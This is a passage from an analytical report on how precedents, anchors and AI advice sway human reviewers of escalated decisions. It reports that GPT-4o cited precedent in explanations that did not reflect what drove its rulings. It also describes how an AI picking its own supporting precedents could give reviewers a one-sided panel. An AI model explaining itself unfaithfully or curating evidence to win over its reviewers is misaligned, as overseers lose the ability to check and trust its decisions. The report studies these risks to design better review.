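The length of the precedents may also have weakened the effect. Those in the 2016 experiment averaged about 37,000 words, or about two and a half hours' reading at 250 words a minute, and the trial judgment was more than four times as long. Judges had 55 minutes for everything, so they could only search or skim. A moderator's ruling may be two lines long, and a reviewer can read five of those in under a minute. Even if short precedents deserve less influence, they might therefore have more than these experiments suggest.

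### A one-sentence precedent in China

A one-sentence summary of a precedent influenced judges in an experiment reported in *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China* (Chen and Li, 2018). The survey drew 407 completed responses from judges in 19 courts. The judges read about a woman who killed her boyfriend in his sleep after living with him for three months and suffering frequent assaults. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court said that a "long-term" victim of domestic abuse who kills the abuser "may" receive a lighter sentence. About half of the judges, chosen at random, also learned that a court in Henan Province had been lenient in a similar case, in which the couple had lived together for two months.

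Among judges who answered the question, 83% of those who had read about the Henan case (161 of 193) thought the leniency provision applied, compared with 74% of those who had not (145 of 196). The difference was 9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 18. The results from the war crimes appeal are compatible with a difference of this size, because the smaller experiment could not rule it out and the larger one could easily have missed it.

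The Henan case had no detectable effect on the sentences. One explanation is the word "may", which let judges accept that the law allowed leniency and still decline to grant it. Chen and Li also consider anchoring. The mention of two months may have made three months seem long without affecting a sentence that judges think of in years. In content moderation, a precedent might persuade reviewers that a post breaks a vague rule without changing the length of the suspension. An organisation that measured only one of those decisions could misjudge the precedent's influence.

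Chen and Li think it unlikely that the judges simply gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, because the judges answered anonymously and in private and had no clear reason to think either answer was the approved one. The Henan case also influenced 385 law students about as strongly as it did the judges. This counts against the explanation that Chinese judges, who answer to superiors and face political pressure, took a ruling that had been left standing as a sign that leniency was safe, since the students face no such pressure.

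Judges who had not yet passed the bar examination, however, did not follow the Henan case. One judge told Chen and Li that this group firmly believes cases have no place in interpreting statutes. Reviewers who believe that every appeal should be decided by the written rule may ignore a panel of precedents for the same reason.

This experiment resembles precedent retrieval more closely than the war crimes appeal does. The judges saw brief facts and an outcome, without reasons, and had to apply a vague standard. But the researchers chose the precedent, described it as similar, and tested only a lenient one, so the experiment cannot show whether a harsh ruling would have had as much influence or whether the judges would have noticed a poor match.

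### A rule, a standard and a cap on damages

The law as a whole might guide judges even if a single precedent does not. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, tested this with 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide a more ordinary dispute. A woman had been seriously injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court had put her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. The judges had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap.

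Half of the eight versions placed the lawsuit in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half placed it in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived at the time. They also varied which state the parties lived in, where the accident happened, and whether the injured woman or the driver was more sympathetic.

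Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that the judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time. The judges were spread unevenly over the eight versions, and giving each version equal weight raises the figure to 61%, with a confidence interval from 46% to 76%. The data are therefore compatible both with guessing and with a fairly strong influence of law. With the same weighting, judges followed the Wyoming rule 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard 45% of the time. The confidence interval for this 32-point difference runs from 2 to 62 points, and Klerman and Spamann say the evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do is weak at best. They found no evidence that sympathy for either party mattered.

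The judges may instead have been avoiding the cap. They chose Nebraska law, which gave the injured woman full compensation, in 69% of cases, although it was correct in only 54%. With the versions again weighted equally, judges followed the law about 76% of the time when it gave her the full amount and 46% when it imposed the cap. The interval for this difference just includes zero. If this explanation is right, judges were reacting to an outcome they thought unjust, regardless of which party they liked. An official reviewing a benefit refusal could likewise think it unjust to apply a rule that leaves a disabled claimant without rent money, and seeing a panel of earlier refusals might do little to change that official's mind.

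### Language models on the same cases

Posner and Saran gave the same cases to language models. In the first version of their war crimes study, released in January 2025, they ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four conditions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, including the 91 law students who took part in the same experiment in Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). Some of the rates are calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

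| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported reversal rather than conviction. The students were about 32 points less likely to uphold it. The defendant's character had no significant effect on GPT-4o or the students.

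Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o "applies precedent correctly", which seems too generous. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 76% of the runs in which the precedent supported reversal. Overall, its decisions matched the precedent in 61 of 100 runs, while 13 of 31 judges made decisions that matched. But a program that upheld every conviction would have matched the precedent in 50 of the 100 runs. Posner and Saran themselves suggest GPT-4o may be biased towards upholding convictions.

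The comparison was also uneven because GPT-4o decided from summaries. The precedents and trial judgments were too long for it to process along with the other documents, so Posner and Saran had it summarise them first. A summary that starts with the main holding is easier to apply than a 37,000-word decision read under a time limit. Judges might have followed the precedent more often if they had received the summary too.

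The car accident study removed this difference, because GPT-5 received all the judges' materials in full. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3 Pro, was correct in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, and three other models in 50% to 79%. All these models are now old, and there is little reason to think newer ones would do worse. As in Yorke's experiment, however, repeated runs of one model are not separate judgments.

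The remaining model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was consistent but not accurate. It always chose the state where the parties lived, so it followed the South Dakota standard every time but never followed the Wyoming rule.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) complicates the claim that models respond to precedents more than people do. It compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that used short case descriptions. Across about 50,000 decisions, precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice. This result may be compatible with Posner and Saran's, because a precedent can change little when a model already applies the written rule in nearly every case. Katz and Zamir's human participants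 responded to precedents, as the Chinese judges did, and had much less to read than the judges in the war crimes experiments.

None of these experiments gave a model a precedent known to be wrong. A model that follows precedents closely would presumably follow a mistaken one just as closely. Such a model would be useful for flagging proposed rulings that depart from earlier ones, but a person would still have to judge whether the departure is an improvement.

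### Errors or discretion

Calling GPT-5 more accurate than the judges assumes that each version of the car accident case has one correct answer. Posner and Saran doubt this for South Dakota. Under its standard, courts weigh several connections, including where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. The state's supreme court had applied the law of the parties' shared home state in two earlier cases, but one side in the experiment argued that those cases were distinguishable because their events were spread over several states.

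One judge chose Kansas law although both parties had lived in Nebraska. The judge reasoned that the accident, the rented car and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, and that the parties had no special relationship such as marriage. Klerman and Spamann's scoring counts this choice as a departure from the law, but Posner and Saran regard it as a judgment the standard arguably permits. If they are right, the headline figures overstate the gap between the judges and GPT-5.

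Some departures were mistakes. Posner and Saran say that when judges misapplied the standard, the most common reason was that they had the wrong state as the injured woman's home. Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for discretion than the standard, yet judges departed from it in about 23% of cases, after equal weighting. A judge who did so to spare the woman the cap may have acted justly, but the rule did not allow it.

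Lawyers have argued about such departures for a century. Formalists hold that judges should apply the law as written, while realists think that judges do, and sometimes should, consider fairness and consequences. The students followed precedent more closely than the judges did, which can support either side. Experience may make judges careless about law, or it may teach them when the law gives a bad result. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a Washington Post columnist as saying that the finding shows either the fallibility of human judges or "their superior wisdom".

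Whether a departure from the rule is an error in an escalated decision depends partly on why the organisation uses human reviewers. It is an error if they are there to apply a fixed rule that the AI sometimes misreads. But if they are there because the rule produces unfair results in unusual cases, some departures are the purpose of the review. A supervisor can distinguish errors from intended departures only if reviewers can record that they understood the precedent and chose not to follow it. Without that option, a reviewer who wants a different result has an incentive to misdescribe the case, and the misdescription then enters the store of earlier rulings.

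### What a cited precedent shows

The written reasons in the war crimes experiment would have misled anyone who relied on them alone to learn what influenced the judges. Posner and Saran found that 61% of the judges mentioned precedent and none mentioned sympathy for the defendant. But the results of the random assignment suggested that the defendant's character influenced the judges and precedent did not.

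This does not prove that the judges were hiding anything, because people often do not know what influenced them. A precedent may also have persuaded some judges even though it had no detectable effect on average, and the count includes judges who mentioned a precedent only to reject it. But a judge who has already settled on an outcome can usually cite a precedent that supports it or explain away one that does not.

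GPT-4o's explanations also did not match what influenced its decisions. In a further test, Posner and Saran told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It still did not favour the sympathetic defendant, but the effect of precedent disappeared, even though 89% of its explanations still cited precedent. Posner said in a lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that it is unclear whether the reasons an AI system gives drive its decisions. For a reviewer, a list of precedents in the AI's explanation is therefore not proof that the system relied on them.

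A precedent can also influence a decision that doesn't cite it. Chen and Li describe a 2014 survey that included 57 Chinese judges who had considered official model cases when deciding their own cases. In their judgments, 32 did not quote, paraphrase or name the model cases, and the other 25 used wording from them without naming the source. Citations may therefore overstate the influence of some precedents and miss the influence of others.

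This matters for an organisation that ranks precedents by how often reviewers cite them, because a ruling could rise to the top of the panel just by being a convenient justification. Reviewers would then see and cite it even more. Logging which rulings a reviewer opened, as Spamann and colleagues did, is more reliable than counting citations, but it shows only that those rulings could have influenced the reviewer.

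An organisation can measure the influence of the panel, or of one particular ruling, by withholding it from a random share of cases and comparing the outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect like the one in China, a rise from 74% to 83%, it would need roughly 300 cases in each group. A large platform could collect these quickly, but a small benefits office might need a year and would have to accept a less certain answer.

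## Experiments on anchoring and automation bias

Hiding the panel of earlier rulings in some cases can show whether those rulings change reviewers' decisions, but not whether reviewers give them the right weight. Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades using numbers that people see before making a judgment, and more recently using advice from AI systems.

### Measuring the influence of an earlier answer

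A common measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first judgment towards the advice, as a share of the whole distance. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give the formula as:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the initial judgment, A is the advice and F is the final judgment. Suppose a moderator would suspend an account for 10 days, then sees that a colleague gave 30 days for a similar post, and settles on 16. The weight is (16 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.3, so the moderator moved 30% of the way to the colleague's ruling. A weight of 0 means the earlier ruling changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the moderator copied it.

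A weight above 0 can be justified. If the colleague is as accurate as the moderator and judged an equivalent case independently, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the expected squared error. A weight of 0.3, which Rosbach and colleagues give as the typical response to advice, reduces it by 42%. As with the jury awards, the best weight is lower for a poorer match, down to 0 for an irrelevant number. So the weight alone does not show whether a reviewer learned from a precedent or was only anchored by it.

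People also change their minds without any advice. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then reconsider their estimates. Participants who saw nothing new still changed 29% of them. An experiment on advice therefore needs a control group that reconsiders without it, or researchers will attribute these changes to the advice.

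When nobody records a first judgment, researchers can show each of two groups a different anchor, then divide the difference between the groups' average judgments by the difference between the anchors. The result is again 0 if the anchors had no effect and 1 if people adopted them.

### Irrelevant numbers in legal decisions

In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave about 50 German legal professionals a shoplifting case and a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. Participants rolled the dice, said whether the sentence should be more or fewer months than the total, then chose a sentence. The average sentence was about 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9. The anchoring index is (7.8 − 5.3) / (9 − 3), or about 0.42. It should have been 0 because the roll was irrelevant to the case.

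In a meta-analysis of experiments on legal decisions, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues found that anchors influenced the decisions on average. The size of the effect is less certain, because journals tend to prefer positive results and researchers can only combine the results they can find. With 26 people in each of two groups, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds about 0.56 standard deviations. If the true difference were 0.3 standard deviations and journals published only significant results, every published estimate in the expected direction from experiments of that size would be at least 85% too large.

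Anchoring has held up better in replications than many findings in psychology. The Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants and found large effects. But it told some participants that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet. Both statements are true, so participants might reasonably have treated them as hints. The evidence that random numbers sway experts comes from much smaller samples.

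This doubt matters less for precedents, because an earlier ruling is more like a hint than a random number. A reviewer has good reason to move towards it but may move too far. The effect may also last. *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (2022) cites research in which an anchor still influenced judgments a week later, so hiding the panel would not fully protect a reviewer who remembers last week's ruling.

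AI systems can have the same weakness. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapted the dice experiment for a model called Jev. Jev had answered nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts at each, but its sentences for shoplifting changed with the total of two dice mentioned before the case. A model that reasons well on puzzles may therefore still be influenced by an irrelevant number in the file.

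### Experts and crowd workers checking AI output

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second time limit. The AI's mistakes were real because it was a working system.

The experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 compared with 0.55), and their typical error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI ended up on the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. In 29, correct advice fixed a mistake. The smaller average error again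 did not mean fewer wrong decisions near a cut-off.

The study's 7% rate of automation bias is the 38 cases as a share of all 560 assessments, including many in which the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong. Wrong advice must therefore have overturned more than 7% of the correct judgments that it contradicted. However, no group made a second estimate without the AI, and some experts would have crossed the 25% line anyway on a second look. The same limitation applies to the 29 corrections.

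Time pressure raised the weight experts gave the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48. After wrong advice, the experts abandoned 19 correct judgments with the countdown and the same number without it. The average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without, though this difference is uncertain because there were so few cases. Still, a moderator with a long queue probably has less time to move away from a bad precedent than these experts had to reconsider a bad estimate.

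The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), used a simpler task. In it, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure. Half of the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the rest also had to correct them.

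Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also left more correct ones alone. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68% against 66%) and no different once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The abstract presents the extra work as a cause of over-reliance, which accounts for the wrong figures they accepted but not the correct ones they left alone.

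Many organisations would want reviewers to give reasons when they depart from a precedent. This experiment suggests that if reviewers can follow the panel with one click but must write a paragraph to depart from it, they will probably depart less often, whether or not the precedent is sound. Requiring a reason for every ruling would remove that imbalance but take more time.

The workers' success also depended on the type of error. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A reviewer might similarly notice that a precedent concerns a video instead of a photograph, but miss that the earlier reviewer misread the exception for news. Making the first three figures all correct or all wrong had no detectable effect on later answers, and neither did a bonus for the most accurate workers. People who viewed AI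 favourably accepted more wrong figures, so a panel may influence some reviewers much more than others.

### Cadets compared with the public

Training may reduce over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

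Across the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. Kahn and colleagues estimate that in trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it in 8% of their answers and the public in 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

The groups differed in many ways besides military training. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar. The cadets got 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 52% for the public. Adjusting for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation, but the study cannot isolate the effect of training.

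Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and take this as evidence of distrust. That figure looks unreliable, because the number of trials behind it is about the same as the total number of easy trials with AI advice. That total includes trials in which the participant had already given the answer the AI then recommended. If the figure includes them too, participants who kept their correct answer were counted as rejecting correct advice.

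The choice of participants matters throughout this research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited them, whereas five of the nine used crowd workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in it. Experienced reviewers may be less prone to this bias than crowd workers, though the pathologists show that experts can be biased too.

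### When the AI declines to answer

An escalated decision may reach a reviewer with the AI's answer, with only a note that the system was unsure, or with neither. In two experiments, people who didn't see the AI's answer still decided differently than they would have without an AI, though the effect differed between the experiments. Designers often assume that hiding the answer prevents this.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI system had been too unsure to classify any of the 80 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw a note that the AI had deferred to them, the AI's best guess, both or neither.

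With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. The note alone raised this to 61.9%, perhaps because people realised the photograph was difficult and looked more carefully. Seeing the AI's guess reduced accuracy on average. Compared with no message, the guess alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, so a correct guess could help less.

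Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. If the two effects stayed the same, showing the guess would help overall once the AI was right more than about 63% of the time (8.7 / 13.8). The AI was right on 58% of all the photographs it deferred in the larger collection. By this estimate, an organisation should hide the AI's answer when low confidence caused the escalation, but might show it when a rule or high stakes did, because the AI may be quite accurate in those cases.

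The second experiment found a drawback to deferral. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with severe breathing problems. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, so each case required three decisions on treatment. Clinicians first treated three patients unaided. For the next six, half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, and the rest saw a message that the AI "defers to you" when its prediction was wrong, and occasionally when it was right. The table covers only the decisions for which the second group would get that message.

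| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction, nearly always wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to normal, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the AI had found no disease, even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that they understood it. The displayed predictions may also have drawn attention away from the missing ones. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but this comparison was exploratory and the two groups differed in other ways.

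The participants in the first experiment answered one question per photograph, while the clinicians answered three per patient and the AI deferred on only some of them. Many escalated decisions resemble the clinicians' task. If a moderation system marks a post as harassment and defers on whether it incites violence, the reviewer may concentrate on harassment. A panel containing only harassment precedents would make this worse. The system could instead list every question the reviewer must answer and retrieve precedents separately for each.

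Precedents may also have more influence on escalated decisions than on routine ones. In the wildlife experiment, seeing the AI's guess increased agreement with it by 11.6 points when people were unsure of their own answer and by 4.5 points when they were confident. Reviewers will often be unsure about the cases an AI system could not settle, and this may make them more likely to follow a colleague's ruling.

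### How a past ruling differs from a machine's recommendation

Unlike a machine's recommendation, a past ruling concerns a different case from the one under review. The reviewer can therefore distinguish the ruling without calling anyone wrong. But following a precedent takes more work than accepting a recommendation, because the reviewer should check that it fits the current case as well as trust its source. A reviewer who skips that check treats a decision about another case as a recommendation for this one.

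The best direct evidence on past rulings as anchors comes from law students. *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) reports an experiment in which students saw earlier cases with harsher or lighter sentences. Seeing harsher sentences made students significantly harsher, while seeing lighter ones had no significant effect, though this does not prove that the two effects differ. If they do, a balanced set of earlier cases would still raise average sentences. The students had no training in sentencing, so professionals might respond less.

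Jurors who saw biased lists of awards also shifted their own awards towards those on the lists. The suggested sentence given to the 299 judges seems to have influenced them more than the precedent did. People can easily copy or adjust an amount but have to interpret a legal holding, so precedents may anchor the length of a suspension more strongly than the decision on whether a post breaks the rules.

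An earlier ruling can help a reviewer mainly by giving reasons. If a colleague writes "restored because the caption reports a public event", the next reviewer can check the caption and disagree with the reason. An outcome without reasons gives the reviewer nothing to check, and if the earlier case is a poor match, it is little more informative than a die roll. However, Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations worsened people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. A persuasive but mistaken ruling could do similar harm.

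Precedents can conflict, whereas an AI system usually gives one answer. A reviewer who sees one ruling of 7 days and another of 30 can tell that colleagues disagree, and has no single figure to copy. But the order on the screen may then matter more, since a reviewer in a hurry might read only the first ruling.

In the aircraft experiment, participants treated advice from humans and AI much the same. They changed their answers slightly more often for an AI adviser, but the difference was not significant in either group. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for advisers with extensive training and testing as for those still in training. A panel could offer similar information about the quality of a ruling by showing whether an expert wrote it, whether an appeal body confirmed it and whether the reviewer who made it had seen earlier precedents.

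### When the AI under review selects the precedents

An AI system that shows similar past cases to justify its decision is giving an example-based explanation. This looks almost the same as a panel of precedents, but it may be meant to explain the AI's decision rather than to help the reviewer make a fresh one.

Suppose a store contains 20 rulings on photographs like the one from the bombing, and reviewers upheld the removal in 10 and restored the post in the other 10. Five rulings drawn at random would all favour removal less than 2% of the time. An AI system that selects the five rulings that best support its own decision to remove a post could fill the panel with removals every time. Each ruling would be genuine and relevant, so the reviewer could check all five without finding anything wrong.

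This can happen without any intention to persuade. If the same model classifies the photograph and searches the store, one misunderstanding affects both steps. A model that mistakes the photograph for gore will remove it and then retrieve cases of actual gore, which moderators rightly removed. These precedents appear to confirm the decision independently, but the model selected them because of the same mistake.

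Experiments with examples have had some encouraging results. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (2023), Valerie Chen and colleagues compared examples with explanations that highlighted the features behind a prediction. The highlighted features increased over-reliance on the AI. People did better with examples, and together with the AI they outperformed people alone or the AI alone. Examples can apparently give people reasons to override a prediction that seems wrong.

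That result does not show what happens when the examples are one-sided. The pathologists' screen also displayed typical examples to explain the AI's estimates, but Rosbach and colleagues always showed the examples and the estimate together, so their separate effects are unknown. A useful experiment would keep the AI's decision fixed and vary only how the precedents are chosen: by the same AI, by a separate search program, or by a program that must include the closest ruling on each side.

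Until somebody runs this experiment, requiring that reviewers see the closest earlier ruling on each side seems a sensible precaution. It could mislead them when nearly all earlier reviewers agreed, because one ruling on each side would suggest much more disagreement than there was. Showing the totals as well (for example, 48 removals and 2 restorations) would correct that impression, though the totals could themselves become an anchor. Using a separate program to search for earlier rulings avoids some mistakes it would otherwise share with the AI it is meant to check, but only if it represents cases differently from that AI.

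### Warnings and hidden outcomes

The easiest countermeasure is to warn people. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested this on language models that grade other models' work. Including earlier scores in the file lowered the ratings from seven of the eight models studied. In one practical task with the older model GPT-4.1, a warning reduced the estimated loss of accuracy to zero, give or take about five percentage points. The paper recommends leaving out irrelevant scores wherever possible.

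Leaving out precedents would also discard whatever reviewers could learn from them. A compromise is to show the facts of an earlier case first and reveal its outcome only after the reviewer has marked it as relevant. Reviewers then could not pick precedents to support a result they already preferred. However, this adds a step to every case, and the outcomes would still anchor reviewers once revealed. The method extends case law grounding, where participants also marked the relevant cases before the program counted the votes.

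### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the AI's answer or the panel. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design and others that made people think before accepting advice. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. People liked them less, and the designs they liked least tended to reduce over-reliance most.

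People who decide first can still be influenced by what they see afterwards. In the aircraft experiment, everyone answered before seeing the advice, and some still abandoned correct answers. Deciding first also creates a new anchor, because people can fail to move away from a starting value they worked out themselves, as *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) explains. A reviewer who has committed to removal may then look for reasons to dismiss a good precedent. Before showing the AI's answer, the study in *Confirmation bias* (2025) let people record that they leaned towards neither option, which may make the first step less of a commitment.

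The main drawback is the extra time reviewers need to consider each case twice. An organisation could limit the two-step review to a random sample or to cases with serious consequences. Besides the protection, it would get a set of independent first decisions. These would show how much reviewers disagree without the panel and, when compared with the second decisions, how far each reviewer moves after seeing it.

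### Comparing cases in pairs

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether people become more consistent when they compare their own decisions. Their 643 participants estimated the prices of the 30 apartments and then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. The figures below are changes from the first estimates to the revised ones. Accuracy means closeness to the listed price, and consistency means closeness to the average of everyone's estimates.

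| Method of review | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no help | About $8,000 (not significant) | About $2,000 (not significant) |
| One at a time, with a program's price estimate | $105,000 | $122,000 |
| Random pairs | None detected | None detected |
| Pairs that the participant had probably ranked differently from most people | $33,000 | $26,000 |
| The same kind of pairs, with the disagreement pointed out | $28,000 | $26,000 |

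Comparing cases therefore helped only when somebody chose the right pairs. Participants who reviewed selected pairs benefited from seeing the two apartments side by side. Telling them as well that most people disagreed with them had no detectable further effect.

The program's price estimates helped far more, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had trained that program on real prices. Most organisations have no record of correct answers for escalated decisions. The program that chose the pairs needed only people's opinions about which of two apartments cost more. Those opinions happened to be a good guide here, since the program ranked about 88% of pairs correctly by listed price. Where most people share a mistaken view, the same method would steer someone who correctly disagreed towards the majority view.

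A moderation team could use this method on suspensions. If a reviewer gave 3 days for a threat and 14 for an insult, but most colleagues consider threats worse, the program would show the two cases together and let the reviewer revise either. Unlike on an ordinary panel, the reviewer would compare their own rulings instead of copying a colleague's figure.

Reviewing the selected pairs took longer than making the original estimates, and training the program required 800 other people to compare 25 pairs each. The method works best after a reviewer has decided a batch of cases, which is a problem when appellants have already received their answers. An organisation might use it to train reviewers, or for rulings that it can hold for a day.

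### Citations that reviewers can check

Some AI tools link each recommendation to the passage that supports it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested one on debt cases in Los Angeles. A creditor can win such a case by default when the debtor doesn't respond, but court staff must first check that the papers meet the legal requirements. The tool indicates whether each requirement is met, quotes the evidence and highlights it in the original document.

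Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the tool. Those with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The largest gains were on requirements such as the date of the last payment, where the evidence was scattered over many pages and checking a quotation is much quicker than finding it.

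Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes but still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. No group received the same recommendations without citations, so the citations may account for only part of the benefit. A quotation can also prove that a document contains a sentence, but another page may still contradict it.

A checkable citation to a precedent would highlight the facts and reasons that make the earlier ruling relevant, next to the matching facts in the new case. Much of the work on such a tool comes before the first review. Worledge and colleagues worked with judges and court lawyers to break the law into precise requirements, and had several people label each of the 188 cases. An organisation with vague rules would have to clarify them first, which might improve its reviewers' decisions even without the tool.

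They labelled the cases afresh rather than assume the court had decided them correctly. The court had granted default judgment in all 188, but 4% had defects that should have prevented it entirely, and 10% should have led to a smaller award. A panel of earlier rulings drawn from these cases would have shown only approvals, even if it cited every decision accurately.

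## Whether an early mistake persists: models and laboratory tests

Several matching rulings are weak evidence that the ruling is right if the later reviewers just followed the first. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a long line of people can settle on the wrong answer even if every one of them reasons perfectly and wants only to be right. In such a cascade, each person follows the earlier decisions and sets aside their own information.

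### The model, worked for a line of reviewers

Suppose that reviewers rule one after another on copies of the same photograph, and that removing it and keeping it are equally likely to be right. Each reviewer studies the photograph and independently forms a private judgment, which is right 70% of the time. Each also sees every earlier ruling, but not the reasons for it. A reviewer who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

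The first reviewer has only their own judgment and follows it. The second can work out the first reviewer's judgment. If their judgments agree, the second reviewer rules the same way. If they conflict, they cancel out because both are equally reliable, and the second reviewer flips the coin.

Now suppose both reviewers removed the photograph. If removal is right, the chance of these two rulings is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. The 0.85 is the 70% chance that the second reviewer also judged correctly, plus half of the 30% chance that they did not. If removal is wrong, the chance is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. From the rulings alone, the third reviewer should put the odds in favour of removal at

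0.595 / 0.195 ≈ 3.05 to 1

A private judgment that the photograph should stay up gives odds of only 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1, against removal. Dividing the odds from the first two rulings by this figure leaves odds of 1.31 to 1 for removal, a probability of about 57%. The third reviewer will therefore remove the photograph whatever they think of it. The fourth reviewer learns nothing new from that ruling, so they and everyone after them face the same choice as the third.

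If the first two rulings differ, they cancel and the third reviewer starts afresh. Each pair has a 21% chance of doing this, so the chance that ten reviewers have avoided a cascade is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400. If p is the accuracy of a private judgment, the chance that the eventual cascade is the right one is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When private judgments are right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), 75.3% of lines settle on the right ruling. The other 25% or so settle on the wrong one, and nothing in the model ever corrects them. The share of wrong lines is 37% if private judgments are right 60% of the time and 6% if they are right 90% of the time.

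Late reviewers still do slightly better than they would alone, with an error rate of 25% instead of 30%. But they would improve much more if they could see all their colleagues' private judgments. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that seeing only other people's decisions always brings less than half of that improvement. When private judgments are 70% accurate, it brings about 18%.

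### What perfect agreement hides

The table compares reviewers late in a line with reviewers who judge the same case independently. Agreement means two reviewers, or two separate groups of 11, reach the same ruling.

| Arrangement | Wrong rulings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
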